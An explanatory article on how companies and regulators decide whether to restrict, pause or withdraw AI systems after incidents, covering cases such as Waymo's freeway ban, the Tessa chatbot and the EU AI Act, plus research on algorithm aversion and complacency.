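# Overcorrection and rollback after AI incidents

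## What is a rollback, and when is it an overcorrection?

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars, barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. Three Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction zone, and a day later another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the ban stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

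An *incident* is an event in which an AI or automated system causes harm, or plainly could have, and people outside the team that runs it learn of it. The owner or the regulator must then decide how much of the system to leave running. A *rollback* is any reduction in what the system may do, from barring a vehicle from one type of road to shutting a product down for good. A rollback is an *overcorrection* if the losses it causes outweigh the harm it could be expected to prevent. *Under-reaction* is the opposite mistake, leaving a system running when the known evidence already justified a rollback.

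### The range of responses and who can order them

The mildest response is a statement, in which the owner explains or apologises but changes nothing. A patch alters the system but leaves its permissions as they were. The mildest rollback is a *restriction*, which removes some uses, places, hours or users and leaves the rest unchanged. A *pause* stops the system for a time, with or without stated conditions for restarting, and a *withdrawal* ends the use of a system or feature with no plan to restore it. A legal ban is the broadest response because it can forbid a whole class of systems, including ones nobody has built yet.

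Developers can restrict an AI model in many ways, especially if people use it over the internet. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a toolkit for developers who discover a danger after release. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter outputs, or forbid high-stakes uses. The last option is shutdown, which ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying the data and equipment behind it. Developers can also combine these tools, for example by cutting off the general public while keeping the model available to an approved list of emergency services. These restrictions depend on the developer controlling access, and O'Brien and colleagues regard them as largely unenforceable once anyone can download the model.

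The company that runs a system can take any of these steps short of a legal ban, and sometimes a regulator can compel it to. In the United States, either the manufacturer or the federal road safety agency can start a car recall, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's 2026 rules for self-driving cars let the department limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out.

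The European Union's AI Act spreads the power across several bodies. National authorities follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*: if a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system itself. Compliance is no complete defence, because under the European Commission's *Article 82* an authority must also demand action on a high-risk system that obeys the Act and is dangerous anyway. ("High-risk" is the Act's label for systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing.)

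Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as the "first tool of choice".

Organisations that use somebody else's AI system can also stop using it, and in Europe they will sometimes have to. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to suspend use of a high-risk system when they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even in normal use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2027 as the start date of the high-risk duties for many systems, and August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

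Legislators impose bans. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick notes that the prohibition covers both purpose-built "nudifier" apps and general systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of weak safeguards. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a related investigation under a different law in January 2026, into the social network X over sexualised images linked to its Grok tool.

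### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Researchers studying pilots and plant operators named both kinds of mistake long before chatbots existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* as overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly, and *disuse* as neglect or underuse of automation. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse and traced many false alarms to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is.

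Suppose one check in a thousand has a real fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one percent of healthy checks. Operators will hear roughly ten false alarms for each true one. Many will learn to ignore the alarm and will then miss the real fault.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See's remedy is *calibration*, which means matching a person's trust to what the automation can do. Trusting it more than that is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trusting it less is distrust, which leads to disuse.

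They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. Outsiders can observe only reliance, so a regulator's trust counts as calibrated when the freedom it allows a system matches the system's reliability on the task.

The words "on the task at hand" matter because a machine can be good at one job and bad at another. Lee and See call trust *functionally specific* when it tracks the separate parts and modes of a system, so that a failure in one mode lowers trust in that mode. Someone without this kind of trust judges the machine as a whole. Institutions can make the same distinction by restricting only the uses where a system fails. A freeway ban makes sense if the cars go wrong in freeway construction zones, but a citywide shutdown would need evidence about how they drive on city streets.

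Misuse and disuse of automation both involve a comparison with an alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces them partly to operators who overlook that they can choose between the machine and the manual method, and partly to operators who misjudge how well one or the other would perform. An institution deciding on a rollback can make the same errors at a larger scale, for example by considering how bad the system is without considering how bad its substitute is.

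### The cost test

Whether a rollback is an overcorrection depends on quantities that the decision-maker could have estimated at the time. The case for it is the harm prevented: the number of failures expected during the rollback, multiplied by how serious each would be. Against that stand the benefit that users lose, the harm done by whatever replaces the system, and the information that nobody collects because the system no longer runs. A rollback is an overcorrection when

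benefit lost + harm from the replacement + information lost > harm prevented,

with every term an expected value on the evidence then available. Under-reaction is the reverse: somebody left the system alone although, for at least one available rollback, the harm prevented would have outweighed the costs.

The harm caused by whatever replaces a withdrawn system is the easiest to overlook. If a robotaxi service is withdrawn, most of its passengers will still travel, many of them in cars with human drivers, who also have accidents. Users can also switch to a rival's less careful product. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries, suddenly shutting down an AI model could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They expect the problem to grow as more users come to depend on a model for more sensitive work. The same withdrawal may therefore do little harm in a product's first week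 but serious harm in its third year, unless users have a fallback ready.

How much information a rollback loses depends on how the company stops the system. On the day of California's ban, Waymo also paused paid freeway rides in its markets outside the state. A company spokesperson wrote in an email quoted by the Associated Press that freeway tests were continuing with trained staff behind the wheel. Such tests let a company keep learning something about the fault while the service is paused, whereas a company that parks every car can learn only from old logs and simulation.

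The test must compare each response with the next milder one. Suppose a system would do 100 units of harm if left alone. A restriction would prevent 90 of them but sacrifice 10 units of benefit, while full withdrawal would prevent all 100 but sacrifice 60. Withdrawal looks justified compared with doing nothing, but going from the restriction to withdrawal sacrifices 50 more units of benefit to prevent 10 more units of harm, so that extra step is an overcorrection. Critics of a shutdown often compare it with a restriction, while its defenders compare it with inaction, and both can be right about their own comparison.

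These terms are hard to estimate. Benefits and harms fall on different people (riders save time, while road workers face the risk), so adding them together is partly a moral choice. People rarely estimate the value of information. A confident verdict is possible mainly when the benefits far outweigh the harms or the reverse. Tools built to make sexual images of children are an extreme case because they have no benefit worth weighing against the harm. For most incidents, an honest estimate will be a range, and sometimes that range will be too wide to show whether the rollback was an overcorrection.

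Hindsight makes the judgement harder, and it misleads in both directions. If a fault has a one-in-ten chance of injuring somebody in the next month, an operator who ignores it will see no injury nine times out of ten and will look sensible afterwards. If the chance is one in a thousand, an operator can reasonably leave the fault for the next scheduled update. But if the injury happens, that decision will look reckless, especially once investigators have found the cause and the earlier warnings seem obvious.

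Rollbacks are also hard to judge in hindsight. A paused system has no further accidents, whether or not it would have had any if it had kept running. Supporters credit the pause with preventing accidents and critics conclude that it was unnecessary, but the absence of accidents is not evidence for either view. The record from before the decision can settle the question, because it shows the known failures, the miles or tasks completed, and the options available at the time.

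### How much one incident should change an estimate

That record also determines how much weight to give a single incident. Suppose two self-driving systems each have an estimated rate of 0.5 incidents per million miles. The first estimate rests on long experience, equivalent to 20 incidents in 40 million miles. The second is little more than an educated guess, equivalent to half an incident in one million miles. Each system then has one incident in its next 100,000 miles.

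Statisticians have a standard method for this, the gamma-Poisson update. The Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events occur when they arrive at a steady average rate. The gamma distribution describes uncertainty about that rate. Its two settings are the *shape*, which acts like a count of past incidents, and the *exposure*, which acts like the miles over which they occurred. Dividing shape by exposure gives the estimated rate. To update the estimate, statisticians add the new incidents to the shape and the new miles to the exposure, then divide again.

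For the well-tested system that means 21 incidents over 40.1 million miles, or about 0.52 per million. For the barely tested one it means 1.5 over 1.1 million, or about 1.36.

| | Well-tested system | Barely tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (incidents) before | 20 | 0.5 |
| Exposure before, in millions of miles | 40 | 1 |
| Estimated rate per million miles before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimated rate after one incident in 100,000 miles | 0.52 | 1.36 |
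| Chance that the true rate is above 1, before | under 0.1% | 16% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 1, after | under 0.1% | 53% |

The incident was about equally surprising in both cases, with a chance of roughly one in twenty beforehand. It affects the two averages differently because one system had been tested much more than the other. The new stretch of road, taken alone, implies a rate of 10 per million. That rate gets a weight of 0.25% in the new average for the well-tested system and 9% for the barely tested one.

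The cost test uses these figures. Suppose the human drivers who would replace the cars cause one comparable incident per million miles. Stopping the well-tested system would then raise the rate from 0.52 to 1, which is worse even before counting the lost rides. Stopping the barely tested system would lower the rate from 1.36 to 1, a modest gain in safety. But the evidence for that gain is thin, because the odds that these cars are worse than human drivers are little better than even, and more driving would provide much more evidence. This is a reason to restrict the system but keep some supervised driving going.

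Either system would need to drive another 1.9 million miles without an incident before its estimate returned to the old value of 0.5. That would take 19 months at 100,000 miles a month, and a system that has stopped entirely would not add any miles.

Most disputes will be about the starting weights. An owner may want to count miles from simulation, from other cities or from an earlier version of the software. A regulator may doubt that those miles are good evidence of how the current version performs on local roads. With a shape of 5 and an exposure of 10 million miles, the same incident would move the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.59 incidents per million miles. The owner and regulator can agree on the method and the facts of the incident and still disagree about whether to stop.

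### Unknown failures and concealment

The update assumes that every incident comes from the same steady process, that incidents are about equally serious, and that they are reported honestly. An incident can violate any of these assumptions, and a stop may then be justified whatever the result of the update.

A previously unknown kind of failure is one such case. If a car fails in a way its designers had not foreseen, the fleet may have driven very few miles in the relevant conditions, however long its general record. Forty million miles on dry roads, for example, are poor evidence about how the cars handle snow. Every car running the same software version may also share the defect, so one event can reveal a fault in the whole fleet, and the next failures may happen close together.

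Concealing incidents does a different kind of damage, because the operator often reports both the incidents and the miles. If the operator of the well-tested system had hidden half of its incidents, the true count would be 40, and the estimate would double to 1 even without a new incident. A regulator who discovers one hidden report does not know how many others there are. California's earlier permit rules addressed a version of this concern. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, incorrect or misleading information in an application was a ground for suspending or revoking a permit, even without an accident.

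Lee and See's account of trust helps explain why these two discoveries weigh so heavily. They base trust on *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether their intent fits the user's goals). An ordinary incident is evidence about performance, and a long good record can outweigh it. An unforeseen failure casts doubt on people's understanding of the process. Concealment casts doubt on the motives of the people behind the machine, and a good safety record cannot remove that doubt if those same people compiled it.

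The exception is easy to abuse because every incident is new in some detail. Legal wording offers little protection. Inside Global Tech points out that California's 2026 rules let the DMV revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" without defining the phrase. It is more useful to check whether the earlier miles included the conditions in which the system failed, and whether its designers had listed that failure among the hazards they tested for. If both are true, the incident belongs in the ordinary count. If either is false, there is a case for pausing the affected uses until somebody has found the cause. Withdrawal needs a further argument, either that no affordable repair exists or that nobody can trust the operator to report on one.

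## How do organisations usually respond to a visible AI failure?

After most AI failures that reach the press, the public record shows no rollback. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a collection of AI and automation controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of them. A product, feature or dataset was discontinued in 4.4%.

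The table gives all ten responses that the researchers looked for. One incident can have several.

| Response | Incidents | Share | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) |
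| Penalty, such as a fine, ban or dismissal | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and governments (101) |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies (39) |

The category of statements includes apologies and promises but also denials, as when Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash.

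Removals, design changes and discontinuations add up to 280. At most 26% of incidents led to one of these changes, since some incidents may have led to more than one. The share of true rollbacks could be lower, because a design change may be only a patch, or somewhat higher, because Xiao and colleagues classify usage bans as penalties. One such ban is the US Federal Trade Commission's order barring the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

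Low rates don't prove that organisations under-react. Some entries concern people who misused a tool. In one, police arrested a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking after he made fake nude images with AI, and an arrest may be a better response to that than withdrawing the tool. In other cases a patch may have been enough. Xiao and colleagues counted responses but did not estimate how much more harm each system would have done, which the cost test requires.

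The researchers produced the counts with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. They gave it each incident's summary and linked articles, had it extract who did what, and then had it label whether each of the ten responses was present. Human coders checked 200 cases, 20 for each response. The model's labels matched theirs 87% of the time for the action and 79% for who took it.

Agreement on discontinuation was 85%, or three errors in 20, and a test that small cannot give a precise estimate of a rare outcome. If three in ten of the reported discontinuations were false positives, the true count would be about 33, or 3% of incidents. If the model instead missed three in ten real discontinuations, the true count would be about 67, or 6%.

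Reliance on news reports may distort the picture more. Journalists favour prominent failures and cannot report changes that companies make quietly. They may also stop following a story before the company has finished responding. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, Xiao and colleagues describe the airline's response as an acknowledgement and a promise to update the system. But *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the airline suspended the chatbot.

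Whether full suspension over a US$482 refund was excessive depends on how many other customers the chatbot would have misinformed and how many it would have helped. Neither team reports those numbers.

Popchanovska and colleagues used a larger set of press reports, 9,705 articles from three incident collections, including AIAAIC. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to extract organisations' responses and found at least one in 6,893 articles (71%). They then tried to sort these responses using a classification that MIT researchers had built from 13 published frameworks, but much of what organisations had done did not fit any of its categories.

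The team therefore added a category for restrictions, which covers removing a system's features and limiting where it may be used or who may use it. They also added a category for avoidance and denial, which covers organisations that reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred. All the new subcategories together received 9,629 of 23,994 labels, or 40%. Restrictions and denials combined account for at most that share, because the new subcategories also include lawsuits, fines, compensation, investigations and staff training. Responses are also counted per article, so a famous failure counts many times, and the figures are better evidence of what journalists report than of what organisations usually choose.

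### Campaigns to end an algorithm

Withdrawal looks much more common in the cases examined in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024). Owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against, meaning that they had decided to stop designing, developing or using them because of their actual or potential harms.

The resulting 60% is not a base rate, because the researchers searched for abandoned systems and chose cases with enough documentation to reconstruct. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single user dropped it. The count includes PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, even though dozens of US cities still had contracts for it after others had cancelled theirs.

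The study is more useful for the order of events. Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out:

- *Discovery*: outsiders learn that an algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
- *Diagnosis*: critics test its outputs or obtain records about its design.
- *Dissemination*: they take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
- *Dialogue*: the owner answers, sometimes by disputing the evidence.
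- *Decision*: somebody chooses to repair, keep or abandon the system.
- *Death*: the owner moves away from the system, and people it harmed may seek redress.

The last four phases took only two days for Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). NEDA released it in February 2022 to help people with worries about eating and their bodies. In May 2023 NPR reported that NEDA had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and intended to replace them with Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which the chatbot recommended counting calories and losing weight, advice that can trigger an eating disorder. A NEDA vice-president accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it. Two days after the screenshots appeared, NEDA announced that it would shut Tessa down.

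The people using Tessa were unusually vulnerable to bad advice, so even a low rate of it could justify shutting the chatbot down. But NEDA had already dismissed the helpline staff who could have answered users instead. The same shutdown would have harmed users less a few months earlier, when those staff were still there.

The response to problems with Takaful, a Jordanian programme that uses an algorithm to allocate cash assistance, was much slower. The government launched it in May 2019 with World Bank funding, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021. A year later, the responsible agency disclosed that the algorithm no longer set the size of payments, which people had called arbitrary and confusing. It still helped decide who was eligible. In June 2023, Human Rights Watch reported that the algorithm was wrongly excluding people in need. It was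 still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

They name seven factors that separate quick endings from slow ones, and several differ between these two cases. Tessa's users dealt with the chatbot directly, while an algorithm that ranks welfare applicants affects people who may not know it exists. Anyone could test Tessa and publish the result, but Jordanian officials refused to release the indicators that Takaful used. Criticism of Tessa also went viral at once. Because Tessa was a stand-alone chatbot, NEDA could switch it off without redesigning a government process.

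The remaining factors are early public notice, the owner's reasons for using the algorithm, and the law. Missouri published a home-care algorithm before using it, which let outside researchers find that it would severely cut many residents' services. Where officials resist, critics may have to go to court. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to settle a case about a benefits algorithm. According to Johnson and colleagues, new laws that ban a type of system work faster than lawsuits under older laws.

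The severity of the harm is not among the seven factors. If the pattern holds more widely, owners will pull public chatbots quickly even after modest harm, while welfare and policing algorithms will stay in use for years despite causing serious harm. Forty hand-picked cases are not enough to establish this, though they do suggest it.

### Rollbacks inside companies

A business survey suggests that rollbacks are routine. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed a customer-facing AI agent had since shut one down or rolled it back. These agents answer customers by chat, email, text message or voice.

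Sinch surveyed 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, according to its *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An outside panel recruited them, and the survey excluded organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

Respondents reported whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Those who answered yes chose one of four reasons. Of all respondents, about 31% chose a leak of personal data, 21% a false answer or a risk to the brand, 17% a lack of auditability and 6% something else. About 23% answered no and 3% did not know.

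This wording covers any rollback in the organisation's history, however short. Software engineers often use "rolling back" to mean returning to an earlier version, which can take minutes and leave a system's permissions unchanged. That counts as a patch under the definitions in the first section, but a respondent could reasonably have answered yes.

Sinch (2026) announced in a press release that 74% of enterprises had rolled back a live agent. But *The AI Production Paradox* (Sinch, 2026) reports that only 62% of the organisations surveyed had agents in service. If the 74% refers only to those organisations, about 46% of all organisations surveyed had rolled back an agent.

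Sinch has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the communications services that such agents run on, and it blames the failures largely on inadequate communications infrastructure. It also reports that 91% of enterprises that had rolled back an agent had considered or were considering a new provider. The 74% figure may still be accurate, but an independent survey asking the same question would be a useful check. Technical leaders were also more likely than business leaders to report a rollback (77% against 69%).

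Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, the rollback rate was 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which would let these organisations see failures that others miss. That is plausible, but at least two other explanations fit equally well. An organisation may have built its safeguards because an agent had failed and been rolled back. Or organisations with mature safeguards may run more agents for longer, so there are more chances for an agent to fail. Sinch found that financial firms with the most mature safeguards were the furthest along in deployment. Separating these explanations would require the dates of the safeguards and rollbacks, and a count of rollbacks per agent or per thousand conversations.

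Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CX Dive that he saw the high rollback rate as almost a positive sign. In his view, companies cannot find every fault before real customers use an agent, and they withdraw it to get it right. That explanation fits companies that can find the fault, but not the roughly one in six respondents who cited a lack of auditability, which Sinch defines as being unable to diagnose what went wrong.

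Thirty-five percent of respondents said the main impact of agent failures was a surge of work for human support staff, and 34% said it was damage to the company's reputation.

### How 4% and 74% can both be true

Xiao and colleagues measured how often an incident ends in discontinuation. Sinch measured how many organisations have ever rolled back an agent, and an organisation can have many failures. Suppose that each failure has a 4.4% chance of ending in discontinuation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one discontinuation after *n* failures is then

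1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ,

which reaches 74% at about 30 failures. A company whose agent talks to thousands of customers a day could have 30 small failures fairly quickly.

Counting milder responses as well reduces the number of failures needed to reach 74%. Removals, recalls and discontinuations together followed at most 15.8% of the AIAAIC incidents, and at that rate eight failures are enough. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, discontinuation is permanent or at least long-term, whereas Sinch's survey counts an agent that is off for one night the same as one that a company scraps.

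Publicity also affects whether a rollback gets recorded. A manager who finds a data leak in an agent's logs and switches the agent off may tell nobody outside the company. That rollback belongs in Sinch's total, but AIAAIC will have no entry for it.

Customer-service agents are also easier to stop than many of the systems in AIAAIC, because human staff can often take over their conversations. A welfare office that has reorganised its work around an algorithm has no ready substitute for it.

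The two figures are consistent with companies often making small, reversible rollbacks in private and seldom announcing permanent ones, though neither source tests this directly. The AIAAIC data do suggest that companies don't usually withdraw a product entirely after a public failure, even allowing for products that disappear and later return in another form.

### Klarna's partial return to human staff

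Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as a firm that went too far with AI and then retreated. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it said was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

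Klarna kept the assistant. Later in 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed retreat. All these figures are Klarna's own.

On this account, Klarna relied too much on the assistant and then made a mild correction, keeping the assistant but adding a human alternative. The case would be hard to find in either kind of data. Klarna described a general decline in quality rather than a single incident that a database could list. Its managers might also have answered no to Sinch's question, since disappointing service is not obviously a "governance failure".

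### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Klarna had to recruit people because it had moved so much of the work to software. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) treats lost human skill as one of several problems that can outlast an AI system. Staff may no longer be able to do the task without it. Office procedures may still require its scores, and old records may still contain its classifications. People it treated unfairly may still be waiting for redress, with no official responsible for providing it. The institution may also have lost the trust of people the system never affected.

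Frimpong's best-documented case is the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 to 2019 used a risk-scoring algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. Government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

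Frimpong's other case is much weaker. Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it after failing to remove its bias against women. He suggests the tool may have left lasting habits among recruiters, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because no independent account of its after-effects exists.

In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, most owners who abandoned a deployed algorithm did not revisit its past decisions. To the researchers' knowledge, employers did not reconsider rejected applicants, and child welfare offices did not reopen closed investigations. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they replaced algorithm-assigned grades with teachers' assessments. A supplier can also continue its business elsewhere after a customer drops its product. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself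 Geolitica, and another police-technology company later acquired some of its intellectual property.

Withdrawal can prevent only future harm, so an official who credits it with ending the harm altogether will overestimate its benefit in the cost test. Lost skills add to the harm from the replacement, because the people who take over may do the job worse than their predecessors did before the system arrived. Both effects favour acting earlier and choosing restrictions that keep some human staff practised at the work.

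Frimpong proposes a checklist for shutting a system down. An organisation would archive the system's outputs and decision logs, check its records for contamination, keep appeals open and name an officer responsible for repairs. He concedes that few organisations will do this voluntarily, since the documents could be used against them in court. He expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly, as in aviation. The checklist is untested. Archiving is its most urgent step, because investigators cannot reconstruct decisions if the organisation deletes the logs along with the system.

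## What does one visible error do to people's trust in a machine?

A system's users also respond to its failures, often before its owner decides what to do. They may abandon it, check its work more closely or carry on as before. Psychologists have studied these reactions in experiments where they know exactly how well the machine performed, which outsiders rarely know after a public incident.

Their best-known finding is *algorithm aversion*: people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still does better than the alternative.

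### The founding experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants bet on forecasts. In three, the task was to predict how well business students had done, using data from their applications. In the other two, it was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model performed the same tasks using the same kind of data.

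In four of the experiments, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in the last experiment it was somebody else. Before choosing, one group watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw only human forecasts, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

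The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Their errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Watching the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

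The size of the effect varied. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between having seen both forecasters and betting against the model was 0.38 in the first student experiment and 0.23 in the one with another person's forecasts, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. (Zero would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The model's lead was much larger in the airline task, so a big advantage may soften the reaction. But the airline participants were online workers rather than visitors to a university laboratory, which could also explain the difference. In the first airline experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model win.

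Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when its real score was 6. Those who had seen both forecasters expected about 16, still far too high but closer. Their expectations of themselves were lower by the same proportion, about 9 states instead of 17, against a real score of about 2. Both groups expected the model to get nearly twice as many states exactly right as they would, but fewer of those who had seen both forecasters bet on it.

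Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the human and the model as forecasters chose the human. Participants rated humans better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a model to keep making an error that a human would learn to avoid.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of one error, because participants saw a series of forecasts, most of them somewhat wrong. The bad forecasts also didn't hurt anybody. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the public sees a single vivid failure, usually without a comparison to human drivers over the same miles.

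### What people think before they see an error

Many people start out preferring the machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some participants learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

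weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose somebody guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 150. The guess moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 10/23, or 43%. Ignoring the advice would give 0%, and adopting it completely would give 100%.

| Task | Advice labelled "algorithm" | Advice labelled as from people |
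|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predict whether one person would find another attractive | 38% | 26% |

When participants in a later experiment had to choose an adviser, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

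The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in Logg's study did not see the algorithm's past errors. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 experiments, and they also chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite the 2015 work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when it claimed only that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make errors.

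The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experts often advise on whether to keep a system, so their reactions may matter more than the average user's.

### How well the finding has held up

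Recent reviews find that people dislike AI only slightly on average, and the dislike seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. The average effect was −0.21 standard deviations, which would put a typical rating of AI at about the 42nd percentile of ratings of the alternative. The effect approached zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. People responded more negatively to robots than to plain algorithms, and more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business.

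A second meta-analysis covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. On this account, a visible error matters because it can change how capable people think the AI is. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to economics questions and found no systematic preference for answers labelled as human.

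These reviews do not refute the 2015 result, because they pool studies of people's general preferences and do not isolate the effect of seeing an error. *Watch Me Improve* (2021), by Berger and colleagues, tested that effect more directly by comparing advisers that participants did not yet know with advisers they had already seen err. Participants relied equally on unfamiliar humans and algorithms. Their reliance on the two differed only after they had seen the advisers make mistakes.

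The evidence therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that, in forecasting tasks, seeing a machine make errors can push people away from it even when it is still the better choice. It doesn't give reasonable support to the broader claim that people distrust machines by default.

### Complacency after long reliable service

Experience can also make people trust a machine too much, because steady performance can lead them to check it less. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants do two manual tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing.

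Complacency makes it harder for people to discover how reliable a system is. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious error in one task out of a hundred. A new user checks everything and soon finds an error. After some months, the user checks only one task in twenty. Over the next 2,000 tasks, the agent makes about 20 serious errors, but the user checks only 100 tasks and has a 37% chance of finding no errors. A user who finds none may remember 2,000 successes, but has evidence for only 100.

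An unchecked error can then cause harm that the user cannot miss. This comes as a big surprise because the user now expects near-perfection, and it shows them that the rest of the unchecked work may contain errors too. A sharp loss of trust is reasonable at this point, because the user's earlier trust rested mostly on work they had never checked. The loss of trust becomes algorithm aversion if the user switches to a worse alternative and stays with it after checking the old work.

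One person could swing from too much trust to too little without any change in the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues observed something close to this in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Participants at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy, but after watching it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. But these were short laboratory sessions. A proper test would follow users for months and record how often they checked the machine before and after its first serious failure.

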